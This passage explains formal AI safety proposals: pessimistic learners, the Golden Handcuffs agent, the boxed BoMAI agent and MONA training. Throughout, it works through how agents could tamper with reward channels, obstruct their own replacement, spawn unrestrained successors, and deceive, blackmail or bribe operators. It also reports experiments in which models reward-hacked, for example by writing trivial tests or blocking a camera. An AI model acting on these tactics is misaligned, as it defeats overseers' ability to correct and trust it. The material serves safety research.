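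In the forum post, Cohen writes that the designers need only an upper bound on the computational complexity of a bad outcome, not a formal definition of it. Such a bound is enough to choose the set of world-models. But to choose $\beta$ they also need a lower bound on $c_E$, which requires some idea of how long a description of the outcome would be. A limit on running time does not bound that length, because a fast program can still be very long.

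### Starting a chain that leads to tampering

The theorem covers actions that cause $E$ immediately, but a learner can also take an action that eventually leads to tampering. For example, the assistant might email a contractor, who replaces the scoring program some weeks later. Sending an email is not unprecedented, and the contractor, not the assistant, makes the change.

Cohen answers that taking an action which eventually causes $E$ with probability at least $p$ is itself an event. It happens as soon as the learner takes the action, so the theorem can apply to it. But he adds that this event may not be in the same complexity class as $E$. A program can check whether a score has just changed by reading the record. To check whether an email will lead to a change, it has to predict what the contractor and many other people will do. If each step has ten possible outcomes, an exact calculation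 over 20 steps has to consider $10^{20}$ futures, and the program would have to repeat it at every step for as long as the assistant runs.

If a plan does not belong to any event the theorem covers, $\mu_E$ still discourages it, though less strongly. Suppose $E$ is the first appearance of an altered scoring program in the server log, and the assistant earns 0.8 at every step until then. If this happens after $k$ steps, the plan is worth

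$$0.8\,(1-\gamma^k)$$

in $\mu_E$. At a discount of 0.99, this is about 0.08 for a delay of 10 steps and about 0.795 for a delay of 500. Uninterrupted honest work is worth 0.8, so a patient plot costs the assistant almost nothing even in the model that is meant to deter it. The proof needs the pessimistic value to be exactly 0, and a plan with a positive value may be the best one available if other models in a very large top set predict trouble from honest work.

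The learner may then leave the last step to its mentor, the manager. When the altered program appears in the log, $\mu_E$ predicts no further reward whatever the assistant does next. Every plan then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the assistant defers, and $E$ happens on a step where the manager chose the action. The theorem's guarantee still holds, even though the assistant's email began the events that led to $E$.

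The earlier example of the coin-tossing mentor, in which heads earns more than tails, shows a similar effect. Suppose an outside observer compares a fair coin with one slightly biased toward heads, and let $E$ be the event that the observer becomes 99% certain that the choices are biased. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who made every choice would cause $E$ only with a small probability, while with the learner $E$ is certain to happen at any $\beta$. Yet by their safety theorem, a learner with a high enough $\beta$ is unlikely to cause $E$ first, so the mentor probably does. Probably the learner avoids the choice of heads that would cause $E$, loses reward by doing so, and therefore keeps deferring until the mentor's tosses happen to cause it.

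For the guarantee to protect against tampering, the firm must be able to trust the manager in situations the assistant creates, as well as in those the manager would meet alone. A manager who would never alter the scoring program on their own initiative may still approve replacing it after weeks of misleading emails from the assistant.

### Actions the mentor would never take

From the theorem, Cohen and Hutter derive a corollary that they call "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". It takes $E$ to be the event that someone chooses an action to which the mentor's policy gives a probability of 0 in the current situation:

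$$E = \{h_{<t}a_t : \pi^m(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = 0\}$$

The mentor can never cause this event, because $E$ contains only actions that the mentor never chooses. The mentor's actions therefore can't set a precedent that would end the guarantee. A sufficiently pessimistic learner is probably never the first to cause the event, so it probably never happens. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the learner never takes an action the mentor would never take also approaches 1.

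The corollary requires that a program can decide, within the same time limit as before, whether the mentor's probability for an action is exactly 0. This may be realistic for a mentor that is a short program with a fixed list of permitted commands. A human manager seldom gives any available action a probability of exactly 0. If the manager has even a one-in-a-billion chance of overwriting a score by mistake, the corollary does not cover that action. Even for actions the manager would never take, $c_E$ may be extremely small, since the program has to describe the manager well enough to identify those actions.

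The corollary also treats each action separately, so the assistant could carry out a plan that the manager never would, as long as the manager might take each step individually. The main theorem can cover such a plan because an event may depend on the whole history, but only if the combination of steps has a short description.

### Tampering as a means to an end

A learner may also want to tamper as a means to something else. For example, an assistant might take control of the scoring computer to stop the firm from replacing the assistant later. Another corollary, "Change is useless", concerns this motive. Cohen and Hutter call an event possibly instrumentally useful if, in some future situation, a policy whose next action causes the event has a value above 0. They show that, with at least the same probability as in the main theorem, $E$ is not possibly instrumentally useful to the pessimistic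 learner as long as $E$ has not happened. The proof is short because such a policy is worth 0 in $\mu_E$ and its pessimistic value cannot be higher. Cohen and Hutter call the result fairly trivial.

The corollary rules out causing $E$ as a means to reward, but the learner may still have a reason to prevent $E$. In $\mu_E$ all reward ends when $E$ happens, even if somebody else causes it. Let $E$ be the first time the log shows that the firm has replaced the scoring program. A cautious assistant would then favour plans under which the firm keeps the old program, even if the new one is better. It might delay the supplier's emails or recommend against the purchase. More drastic steps, such as locking the operator out of the server, would probably be new events themselves, with a pessimistic value of 0. The theorem does not prevent milder obstruction through ordinary actions, and the firm might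 struggle to tell it from honest advice.

### What such pessimism leaves the learner able to do

The values of $\beta$ above make Cohen's and Shah's doubts about the usefulness of a safe learner more concrete. Cohen and Hutter hoped that a 99% pessimistic learner could outperform people, but the theorem requires one that disregards only the last billionth of its posterior weight. Far fewer patterns are certain enough for such a learner to act on.

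This takes fairly little extra evidence. Suppose a false world-model predicts disaster from a common kind of booking and starts with the same weight as the true model. Each time the manager makes such a booking safely, the false model's weight relative to the true model halves. An assistant with a $\beta$ of 0.99 can disregard the false model after about 7 bookings, and one with a $1-\beta$ of $10^{-9}$ can do so after about 30. The manager can demonstrate a common task 30 times without much trouble, but not a task that comes up once a year.

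Some models are harder to rule out because only the event itself can refute them. In one such model, the first reply written in Portuguese ends all reward. English replies provide no evidence against this model, so the assistant waits for the manager to answer a Portuguese message. The proof applies to harmless unprecedented events exactly as it does to a first forgery. In his comment on the forum post, Shah gives the example of a big red button that the learner will probably never press unless it has seen the mentor press it.

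The firm therefore cannot extend the protection to subtler kinds of tampering without also blocking a larger number of useful new actions. About two million programs are at most 20 bits long, and about two trillion are at most 40. Many of these programs do nothing sensible, but the number of harmless first-time actions that the assistant leaves to its manager can grow on a similar scale. Some of those actions would do the work better, in ways the manager has never thought of.

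Shah's worry that a safe learner might always defer therefore remains, because Cohen and Hutter's performance results set no time by which deferral must become rare. An assistant that still defers on nearly every step after several years earns the firm about as much as the manager would alone, and the firm must still pay the manager to make nearly every decision. If the assistant begins to act for itself, it can take over tasks the manager has already shown it, but a person must still be the first to take each simple new kind of action.

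## Making novelty costly by widening the range of possible rewards

A pessimistic learner ignores every world-model outside its top set, which is why the theorem on unprecedented events needs a $\beta$ so close to 1. In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed the Golden Handcuffs agent, which has no top set. Like the averaging assistant that tested tampering, it maximises expected value over all its world-models, but it believes its reward could fall much further.

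Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the learner's prior includes world-models in which reward can fall as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number the designers choose. Once the learner has earned good rewards for a long time, an unfamiliar scheme can improve on them only slightly, while in some world-models it leads to an enormous loss.

In the office illustration, the tampering test was worth about 0.917 and honest work 0.8. Suppose the assistant also gives a probability $p$ to a world in which honest work still earns 0.8 but any forgery brings $-L$ forever. If $L$ is 1,000, honest work is better than the test once $p$ exceeds about one in 8,600. If $L$ is $2^{30}$, or about a billion, a probability of one in nine billion is enough. The harsh world's influence is proportional to its probability, so there is no cutoff below which it stops counting.

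### When a mentor takes over

The learner gives up control in two situations, one of which is a safety deferral. At each step it computes $V_\xi^*(h_{<t})$, the highest expected value that any policy has when the learner averages over all its world-models. If this value is $-1$ or lower, a mentor acts. Real rewards are never negative, so only imagined negative rewards can bring the value that low. The 2020 query rule compared the rewards that the mentor and the learner would earn, but this rule does not use the mentor's.

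To explore, the learner also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. The mentor then acts for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps in a row, or about 230 steps at step one million if $\gamma$ is 0.99. So the assistant can watch its manager finish whole tasks, which it rarely could when it decided at random at every step whether to hand over control. With this $\gamma$, exploration takes up at most about half of the first billion steps and 7% of the first trillion.

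### Measuring novelty by the length of a program

To prove that imagined losses deter new actions, Ebtekar and Cohen need a measure of how new a situation is. They imagine a universal computer, $U$, that reads the history $x$ one bit at a time while it runs a program $p$. The notation $U(x,p)\downarrow$ means that the program halts when it has read exactly $x$ and nothing more. The stopping complexity of $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that does this:

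$$K_{\text{stop}}(x) = \min\{|p| : U(x,p)\downarrow\}$$

The program only has to recognise when the history ends, not reproduce it. "Halt when an action first overwrites a stored score" might take 20 bits, however many years of work came before. A routine email to a regular client usually has no such short description, so a program might have to count emails and halt at the 48,213th.

A related quantity, the stopping probability, counts every program that halts at $x$ and gives shorter ones more weight:

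$$M_{\text{stop}}(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(x,p)\downarrow} 2^{-|p|}$$

A moment's stopping probability is the probability that a program written by tossing coins would halt at exactly that moment. Along any single history, these probabilities add up to less than 1. Fewer than a thousand moments in the assistant's whole life can therefore have a stopping probability of one in a thousand or more, which means novelty in this sense must be rare.

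The assistant's first steps all count as novel, because "halt at step 5" is a short program. If $L$ is large, the manager therefore starts out in charge without a separate rule for a training period.

### Why a first forgery has a low value

The safety proof combines any world-model that fits the history so far with a program that reads the history and halts at the present moment. The resulting world-model matches the original until the program halts, and every reward after that is $-L$. Combining them takes $|i|$ extra bits, whatever the two programs are.

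The learner's prior contains all these combinations. Adding them up, Ebtekar and Cohen show that the learner must give at least the following probability to a reward of $-L$ from now on:

$$P(\text{reward is } -L \text{ from now on} \mid h_{<t}) \;\ge\; 2^{-|i|}\,M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})$$

Value is $-L$ if this happens and at most 1 if it does not, so

$$V_\xi^*(h_{<t}) \;\le\; 1-(L+1)\,2^{-|i|}\,M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})$$

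Suppose that joining two programs takes 9 bits and that a 20-bit program recognises the first forgery. The learner then assigns a probability of at least $2^{-29}$, about one in 540 million, to a permanent loss after the forgery. If $L = 2^{30}$, this probability is enough to bring the value just below $-1$.

The bound also applies to a history that ends in an action the learner is only considering, so forging a score for the first time has a value below $-1$. The learner acts for itself only if its best action has a value above $-1$, so it never chooses that first forgery.

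As in the 2020 proof, confidence in the proximal model does not weaken the argument. The 2020 proof added a disaster only to the true environment, but the new proof adds one to every world-model that fits the history, so the true environment's weight does not matter.

### How many precedents the protection survives

Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that decides whether a history belongs to an event $E$, and let $C$ be a constant that does not depend on the event. Ebtekar and Cohen derive a simple condition. If

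$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

the learner never causes $E$ until one of its mentors has. For a forgery with $K(E)+C = 30$, $L$ has to be at least $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion. For the idealised learner this holds with certainty, whereas the 2020 theorem left a small probability of failure. It also covers events that take a program a very long time to detect.

The condition is a special case of a result about repeated events. The learner can cause the $n$th occurrence of $E$ only if

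$$n\log_2^2(n+1) \;>\; L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

If the right-hand side is 1,000, the learner cannot cause $E$ before its 37th occurrence, because the left-hand side is about 977 when $n$ is 36 and about 1,019 when $n$ is 37. Mentors must have caused the first 36. A few precedents do not end the protection because, as before, counting occurrences adds only a few bits to a description.

A firm whose manager sometimes corrects a stored score in the assistant's place can estimate how many corrections it will need and increase $L$ to allow for them.

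| Occurrences that the learner must not cause | Factor by which $L$ must exceed $2^{K(E)+C}$ |
|---|---|
| The first | 1 |
| Any of the first 10 | about 120 |
| Any of the first 100 | about 4,400 |
| Any of the first 1,000 | about 99,000 |

### The price in deferrals and lost reward

A larger $L$ makes the learner defer more. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the expected number of safety deferrals over the learner's whole life, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment:

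$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of safety deferrals}] \;\le\; \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The bound assumes that the true environment never gives a negative reward. For the predicted value to fall to $-1$, the learner must assign an average probability of at least about $1/L$ over future steps to rewards being negative or never arriving. Each time such a prediction fails, the learner gains evidence for the true environment, so a learner that starts with weight $w$ on the true environment can make only a limited number of these mistakes.

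| $K(E)+C$ | Smallest $L$ that protects against a first occurrence | Bound on safety deferrals if $\gamma=0.99$ and $w=2^{-100}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about $10^6$ | about $7\times10^9$ |
| 30 | about $10^9$ | about $7\times10^{12}$ |
| 40 | about $10^{12}$ | about $8\times10^{15}$ |

At one step per second, $7\times10^{12}$ steps take more than 200,000 years. But this is an upper bound, and the real number of deferrals could be far smaller. With 9 bits for joining programs and an $L$ of $2^{30}$, the safety proof requires a deferral only where the stopping probability is at least about one in a million. Fewer than about a million steps in any history can meet that condition, and a million steps take about 12 days at the same speed. The learner may also defer at other times, and nobody has calculated how often it would in a realistic office.

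The complexity of the office matters much less than it did in 2020. If describing the office takes 1,000 bits instead of 100, the bound on deferrals grows only tenfold and the required $L$ stays the same.

Ebtekar and Cohen also bound how much reward the learner loses compared with its mentors. At each step, they measure how far the value of the learner's policy falls short of that of the best mentor who could take over from the same history. The expected sum of the squared shortfalls over $T$ steps grows no faster than $T^{2/3}\ln T$, so the average squared shortfall goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter had no such rate for their pessimistic learner.

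The rate has very large constants because some terms contain $L^2$ and one contains roughly $L^3$. With a single mentor, an $L$ of $2^{30}$ and the same $\gamma$ and $w$, the bound on the average squared shortfall falls to 0.01 only after about $10^{67}$ steps. So for any real firm, the theorem shows that performance eventually improves, but it gives no useful estimate of when.

### What the agent does about tampering

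If $L$ is large enough, the assistant is never the first to overwrite a stored score, even briefly and in a way nobody would notice. If a software fault or a dishonest employee causes a simple new event instead, the assistant hands over to its manager as soon as the event appears in its history. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor can then take any precaution, including shutting the agent down.

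The design also discourages slow tampering plots better than the 2020 design did. Suppose an email to a contractor will lead to an altered scoring program, which the assistant will see in the server log 500 steps later. The assistant's value would then be $-1$ or lower, compared with about 0.8 for continued honest work. With a discount of 0.99, sending the email lowers its current value by at least 0.012. This loss is part of the average that the learner maximises, whereas in the 2020 design it appeared in only one of the pessimistic learner's world-models and trouble elsewhere in the top set could outweigh it. The margin is still small, and it disappears if the assistant fails to foresee what the contractor will do.

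As in the 2020 design, the same aversion gives the assistant a motive to prevent new events. Suppose the firm plans to replace the scoring program in 30 steps, and the assistant expects a value of $-1$ from then on. Its value today is about $-0.53$, which is too high to trigger a safety deferral. If it could prevent the replacement by giving up all reward for those 30 steps, its value would rise to about 0.59. It could still try to do so through ordinary actions, which the guarantee does not cover. If it expected a much larger loss, its value would fall below $-1$ before the replacement, and the manager would already be in control.

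Flattery remains hard to prevent because distinguishing it from ordinary praise takes a long description, and each extra bit of that description doubles the $L$ the firm needs.

Ebtekar and Cohen concede that the agent treats good and bad novelty alike. For example, if no mentor has ever closed the monthly accounts in a single day, and a short program can recognise when this happens, the assistant cannot be the first to do it. They suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe. But the guarantee against an event ends once the event has occurred enough times, whichever mentor caused it, so a firm that adds a bold manager to a team of careful ones also depends on the bold manager to avoid harmful events.

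Ebtekar and Cohen also say the feasibility of safe mentoring needs study, because each mentor inherits situations that the assistant and the other mentors created.

### What an approximation would have to preserve

No computer can run the agent, because its prior covers every environment that a program can approximate from below. Limiting the running time of the world-models, as Cohen and Hutter did, would still leave a very slow algorithm. Ebtekar and Cohen see more promise in neural networks, since some recent work attributes their success to how well they approximate this kind of universal prediction.

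Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, examines what would happen to the deferral rule if a learned model replaced the ideal one. He considers episodes of fixed length. Let $b$ bound the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any outcome, under any policy the learner considers, and let $\zeta$ be the error from imperfect planning. The two models are certain to agree on whether to defer if

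$$|V_\xi^* - (-1)| \;>\; (L+1)\,b+\zeta$$

If the ideal value is 0.8, $L$ is $2^{30}$ and planning is perfect, then $b$ has to be below about $1.7\times10^{-9}$. An approximation with a larger error might still lead to the right decision, but this result would not guarantee it.

The designers could make the learned agent defer more readily by raising the threshold from $-1$ to $-1+(L+1)b$. Suwandi proves that it would then defer whenever the ideal agent would. But if $b$ is one in a million, the new threshold is above 1,000. No value can exceed 1, so the agent would defer at every step.

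Training gives the least assurance about rare situations, where the agent most needs an accurate model. Suwandi shows that if training reaches a situation with probability $p$, the model's error from that point on can be $1/p$ times its average error per episode. There is no guarantee for situations that training never reaches, which include a first forgery if the training data contain only honest work.

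In one of his examples, an agent makes a series of two-way choices and receives a reward at the end. With 30 choices, random training tries any particular sequence about once in a billion episodes. The model predicts a reward of 3/4 for one sequence that really earns 1/4, and is right about all the others, which earn 1/2 on average. Its average training error is less than a billionth of a bit. But the planner picks that sequence every time, because its predicted reward is the highest. The sequence can be as simple as making the same choice 30 times, so training may still miss a sequence that has a short description.

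A learned agent can still be unsafe even if it defers exactly when the ideal agent does. Suwandi describes two equally likely tasks and two possible actions. The first action earns 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, and the second action does the reverse, so both have an expected reward of 1/2. The ideal planner breaks the tie in favour of one action, but a learned planner slightly overrates the other and chooses it. Neither defers, yet in one of the tasks the ideal planner always succeeds and the learned planner always fails. Suwandi stresses that this does not contradict the theorems about the ideal agent, but an approximate version needs a separate guarantee for how it acts between deferrals.

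### A successor without the restraint

Ebtekar and Cohen compare their Golden Handcuffs agent with proposals for an agent that lets people switch it off. One such agent plans as if its off-button will never work, so it has no reason to guard the button. But it may learn that people will scrap a machine that fails to stop, so it may pretend to be off when they press the button. It would then be vulnerable to losing reward, and might seek power to protect itself. The Golden Handcuffs agent likewise plans as if it will never hand control to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust because its own predicted value triggers the handover, and a mentor can redirect it or shut it down if something unexpected goes wrong.

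But the handover affects only the original agent. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might create a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who takes over from the original may be powerless to stop it. For example, the assistant might write a program to handle invoices and run it on a rented server. If managers often launch programs, launching another is not a new event. The assistant would have a reason to avoid launching the program if it foresaw that the program would overwrite a score, because the forgery would appear in the assistant's own history. But it might build the program to save time, without predicting what the program would later learn to do. When the first forged score arrives, the assistant yields to the manager as designed, but the program keeps running on the rented server.

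## Boxing and episode limits

Boxing means isolating the learner, physically or informationally, while it acts. For example, a learner confined to a sealed computer could not have rented the server on which the invoice program keeps running. An episode limit is a point after which rewards do not count in the learner's objective. Both measures reduce what the learner can gain by tampering, so they can restrain even a learner that is certain that reward follows the typed number. Pessimism instead changes how the learner judges a plan to tamper.

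### How the gain grows with the steps that count

Suppose the office assistant is certain that it can take over its scoring by spending ten steps without reward, and that it will then receive a 1 at every step. Honest work earns 0.8 per step. If $m$ more steps count ($m$ being at least 10) and the assistant simply adds up their rewards, seizing the reward channel gains it

$$(m-10)-0.8\,m \;=\; 0.2\,m-10$$

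| Steps that still count | Honest work | Seizing the channel | Gain | Chance of success above which seizing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 10 | −6 | never pays |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 0 | never pays |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 190 | 0.81 |

The last column assumes that a failed attempt leaves the assistant with no reward for the rest of the episode. In a short episode, the attempt takes too long to be worthwhile, even if it is certain to succeed. The ten lost steps hardly matter in a long episode, and the assistant will make the attempt even at a substantial risk of failure.

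In general, if a seizure takes $k$ steps and honest work earns $h$ per step, seizing earns more than honest work when the episode length $m$ exceeds $k/(1-h)$. A firm that scored honest work at 0.95 could allow 200 steps instead of 50. But the safe length depends on the fastest method of seizure, which the firm does not know. If honest work earns 0.8 per step and a more capable assistant can take control in one step, seizing earns more in any episode longer than five steps. If a single persuasive message brings a perfect score at once, seizing earns more in an episode of any length.

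An episode limit also makes experiments less attractive. With $m$ steps left, a one-step test gains $0.2\,m$ if the proximal model is right and loses 0.8 if the distal model is right, so the averaging assistant runs it only when the odds on the proximal model exceed $4/m$. With 100 steps left, odds above 1 to 25 are enough, the same threshold as at a discount of 0.99. With one step left, the proximal model has to be more than four times as likely as the distal one.

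### The sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine an episode limit with a box. They call their agent BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and an episode goes as follows:

1. The operator starts the episode, and the door locks.
2. BoMAI prints a text on a screen. The operator reads it, then enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
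3. This exchange repeats for a fixed number of steps, unless the operator presses a button to open the door.
4. If the operator presses the button early, the computer completes the episode before the door opens, giving a reward of 0 and an empty reply for each remaining step.
5. The operator leaves. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it.

BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. Its actions cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that reward, so power over the outside world is useless to it. In terms of the formula above, any seizure that needs outside help takes longer than the episode, however long the episode is. The operator is there because no program can yet judge how well some tasks are done, such as constructing a good argument. Cohen and colleagues do not regard the operator's presence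 as a safety measure.

A second person, the mentor, explores for BoMAI. At the start of each episode, BoMAI estimates how much it would learn about the world and the mentor's policy if the mentor chose the actions. The probability that the mentor takes the episode is proportional to this expected information, capped at 1. The mentor keeps control for the whole episode, so BoMAI sees complete tasks.

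BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the expected sum of its squared exploration probabilities is finite, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The bound on that sum divides by the prior weights of the true environment and of the mentor's true policy. If each had a weight of $2^{-100}$, dividing by them alone would multiply the bound by about $10^{60}$, making it too large for the firm to use in planning its staffing.

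The box prevents BoMAI from doing much of what the firm wanted from an assistant, such as sending mail, booking travel or paying invoices. BoMAI can still draft a reply or propose a schedule, which the operator can act on after leaving the box.

### A belief that would undo the box

When BoMAI acts for itself, it plans with only the world-model that was most probable at the start of the episode. In the terms used for pessimism, its top set always contains exactly one model. The room therefore restrains BoMAI only if that model represents the room correctly.

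Cohen and colleagues describe how boxing might fail. The operator's scores are stored in a memory cell on the computer. BoMAI could model its reward as whatever that cell eventually contains, and might look for a way to trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that alters the cell. If nobody has ever altered the cell, this model and one in which reward is the number the operator enters predict every past observation equally well. But the memory-cell model gives BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world, which a causal diagram of the room does not show. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent can misbehave even when its causal diagram is well-behaved.

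Their remedy is a prior that penalises memory use. Each world-model is a program that predicts observations and rewards during an episode using at most $\ell$ cells of working memory, but has unlimited memory between episodes. A model's prior weight is proportional to $\lambda^{\ell}$ times a factor that depends on the program, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.

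The penalty favours the intended kind of model because the box separates the room from the outside world. A correct model can wait to simulate the outside world until the episode is over, when memory use is not penalised. The memory-cell model has to predict what the operator will do outside before it can output the episode's rewards, so it must simulate part of the outside world while memory use is still penalised. If this takes 1,000 extra cells and $\lambda$ is 0.9, the penalty divides the memory-cell model's weight by about $10^{46}$.

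The same penalty also applies to the true model, which needs memory to represent the room and the operator's behaviour. A smaller $\lambda$ therefore gives the true model less initial weight relative to cruder models that need less memory, so BoMAI needs more evidence before it prefers the true one.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts corresponds to some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the actions of the same episode. They prove that, for the model $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ with which BoMAI plans in episode $i$,

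$$\lim_{\lambda\to 0} P\big[\text{there is an } i_0 \text{ such that } \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign for every } i>i_0\big]=1$$

If the memory penalty is severe enough, BoMAI therefore probably reaches an episode after which it never plans with a model that gives it a reason to seek outside power.

The proof first shows that the model BoMAI chooses eventually predicts the results of BoMAI's own policy almost perfectly. It then shows that, with a small enough $\lambda$, the chosen model probably also ends up using no more memory than the true one. It assumes that any model that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory than the true one, so BoMAI cannot keep choosing such a model if both results hold.

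The theorem also assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among BoMAI's hypotheses, and that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm. But the argument depends mostly on the assumption about memory, which is based on the intuition that describing a room and part of the outside world takes more memory than describing the room alone. A model might describe the room slightly less exactly and use the freed memory to describe part of the outside world. The assumption rules this out only for models whose remaining error is small enough, and nobody has shown how small that is for a real room.

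Cohen and colleagues tested the idea loosely on ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of simulated environments. For each task, they found the most compact neural network among the better-than-average entries. The width of its largest hidden layer tended to grow with the number of variables describing the task, from 20 units for a task with two variables to 400 and 1,600 for two tasks with 24. The fourfold difference between the two 24-variable tasks means that something besides the number of variables also matters. Cohen and colleagues consider the data inconclusive and say a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

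The theorem sets no bound on when the last dangerous episode occurs. Cohen and colleagues cover the time before it only with an informal argument, which they repeat in the 2021 version of the paper. They argue that BoMAI can learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this many times. They expect it to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to plan anything elaborate there.

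### Pressure on the operator

A model in which reward is the number the operator enters is benign, even though it is a proximal model. The theorem therefore does not rule out any tampering inside the room, which contains only BoMAI and the operator. BoMAI gains reward by giving an answer that convinces the operator, whether or not the answer is correct.

Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may deceive its operator but do not consider this dangerous, because people can discover the deception and try again. If an answer that persuaded the operator turns out to be wrong, a team can examine a new proposal and, in the next episode, ask BoMAI for the best argument against it. The episode limit helps because BoMAI gains nothing in the new episode by defending what it said in the old one. The procedure works only if someone can eventually recognise a bad answer and acting on it in the meantime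 does no lasting damage.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to harm the outside world unless the operator gives it high scores, and since it does not care what happens there, it would have no reason to call off the threat. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. They add that worldwide catastrophe would probably not be the most credible threat BoMAI could make.

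This reply depends on an operator who stays calm and understands the arrangement. It also doesn't account for bribes. BoMAI might print a list of profitable share trades and ask for perfect scores in return. The operator could check that the reasoning looks sound, enter the scores and use the list after leaving. The trades' effects on other people don't change BoMAI's reward, so it has no reason to make them harmless. Having several operators watch each other would make bribery harder, but BoMAI could try to persuade the whole group.

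Because rewards are zero after an early exit, BoMAI also has an incentive to keep the operator inside, for instance by promising an important result a few steps later. If 50 steps remain and BoMAI expects a reward of 0.8 from each, it loses 40 units of expected reward when the operator opens the door. A fixed maximum episode length limits how long BoMAI can gain from delaying the exit.

### Leaks and later episodes

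The argument holds only if no information leaves the room before the episode ends. If BoMAI could reach an accomplice outside during an episode of 1,000 steps, a ten-step seizure would again gain it 190 units of reward. Cohen and colleagues propose a room they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a cage that blocks electromagnetic signals. The operator enters text by interrupting laser beams and cannot reach the computer, which sits in a concrete wall. If pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure.

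Vibrations through the solid support holding up the glass box are the hardest leak to stop. Cohen and colleagues suggest cancelling most of the vibration and masking the rest with random noise, but they leave the engineering unsolved. They aim to keep the leaked information below a chosen number of bits rather than eliminate it. Their argument also assumes they have listed every way information can travel.

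Once the door opens, the operator can act on anything BoMAI has said and pass it on. The box delays BoMAI's influence on the outside world until it can no longer affect that episode's reward, but does not prevent it. If BoMAI persuades Monday's operator that generous scores encourage good work, the operator may repeat this to colleagues, who then give BoMAI higher scores on Tuesday. BoMAI had no reason on Monday to plan for Tuesday's scores, but it had a reason to persuade the operator because doing so also raised Monday's scores.

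BoMAI also retains what it learns between episodes. It would not run an experiment in one episode to benefit the next, but if an accident shows that a forged number counts as reward, it begins every later episode with that knowledge. A firm could also weaken the episode limit by trying several versions of an assistant and keeping the one with the highest scores over a month. This favours any version whose behaviour on one day happens to raise scores on later days, even though no version aims at this.

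### Approval in place of foresight

The formula for the gain from tampering suggests the shortest possible limit, a single step. But a learner that counts only its next reward is a poor planner, because the early steps of a project often earn nothing. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that an overseer supply the missing foresight. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In a situation $s$, training favours the action with the highest value of

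$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must give this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

Suppose the office assistant asks for access to the scoring computer. Ordinary training makes this request more likely if higher scores follow twenty steps later, even if nobody understands why. MONA makes it more likely only if the manager looks at the request itself and thinks it is a good idea.

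Farquhar and colleagues study reward hacking, in which a learner gets high reward in a way its designers would not want. This includes gaming a bad rule and tampering. They call reward hacking multi-step when it requires at least two steps. They compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards and approval for each method. The only difference was whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

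In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the models with ordinary training earned more of the measured reward, but those trained with MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests. The starting point was somewhat artificial because the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, to leave room for training to improve it.

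The second environment also had two steps. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary. In the invented data, the rewarded decision matched the applicant's finances in 70% of cases and the applicant's nationality in all of them. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$. With ordinary training, the model exceeded this average by learning to make the summary's tone more favourable or more doubtful depending on nationality. A monitor that looked for references to nationality imposed penalties of less than 0.002 out of 1. A model trained with MONA scored roughly the best possible without using nationality, and its decisions stayed about the same when Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality in the application.

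The third environment comes closest to tampering with a reward channel. On a four-by-four grid, a learner can push two boxes into a hole, but its designers want it to push in only one. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The learner can instead block the camera's view with one box and then get both boxes into the hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. The second box makes up for 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so getting both boxes in always earns more reward than stopping at one.

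Farquhar and colleagues calculated the learner's policy for different numbers of steps of lookahead. It did not learn to block the camera with one step, but blocking became more common as lookahead increased. They also trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training ended with a blocked camera and MONA with a single box in the hole. A network that always blocked the camera at the start unlearned the habit under MONA, so MONA does more than steer exploration away from tampering. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces this environment from the published code and confirms the difference between ordinary PPO and PPO with MONA.

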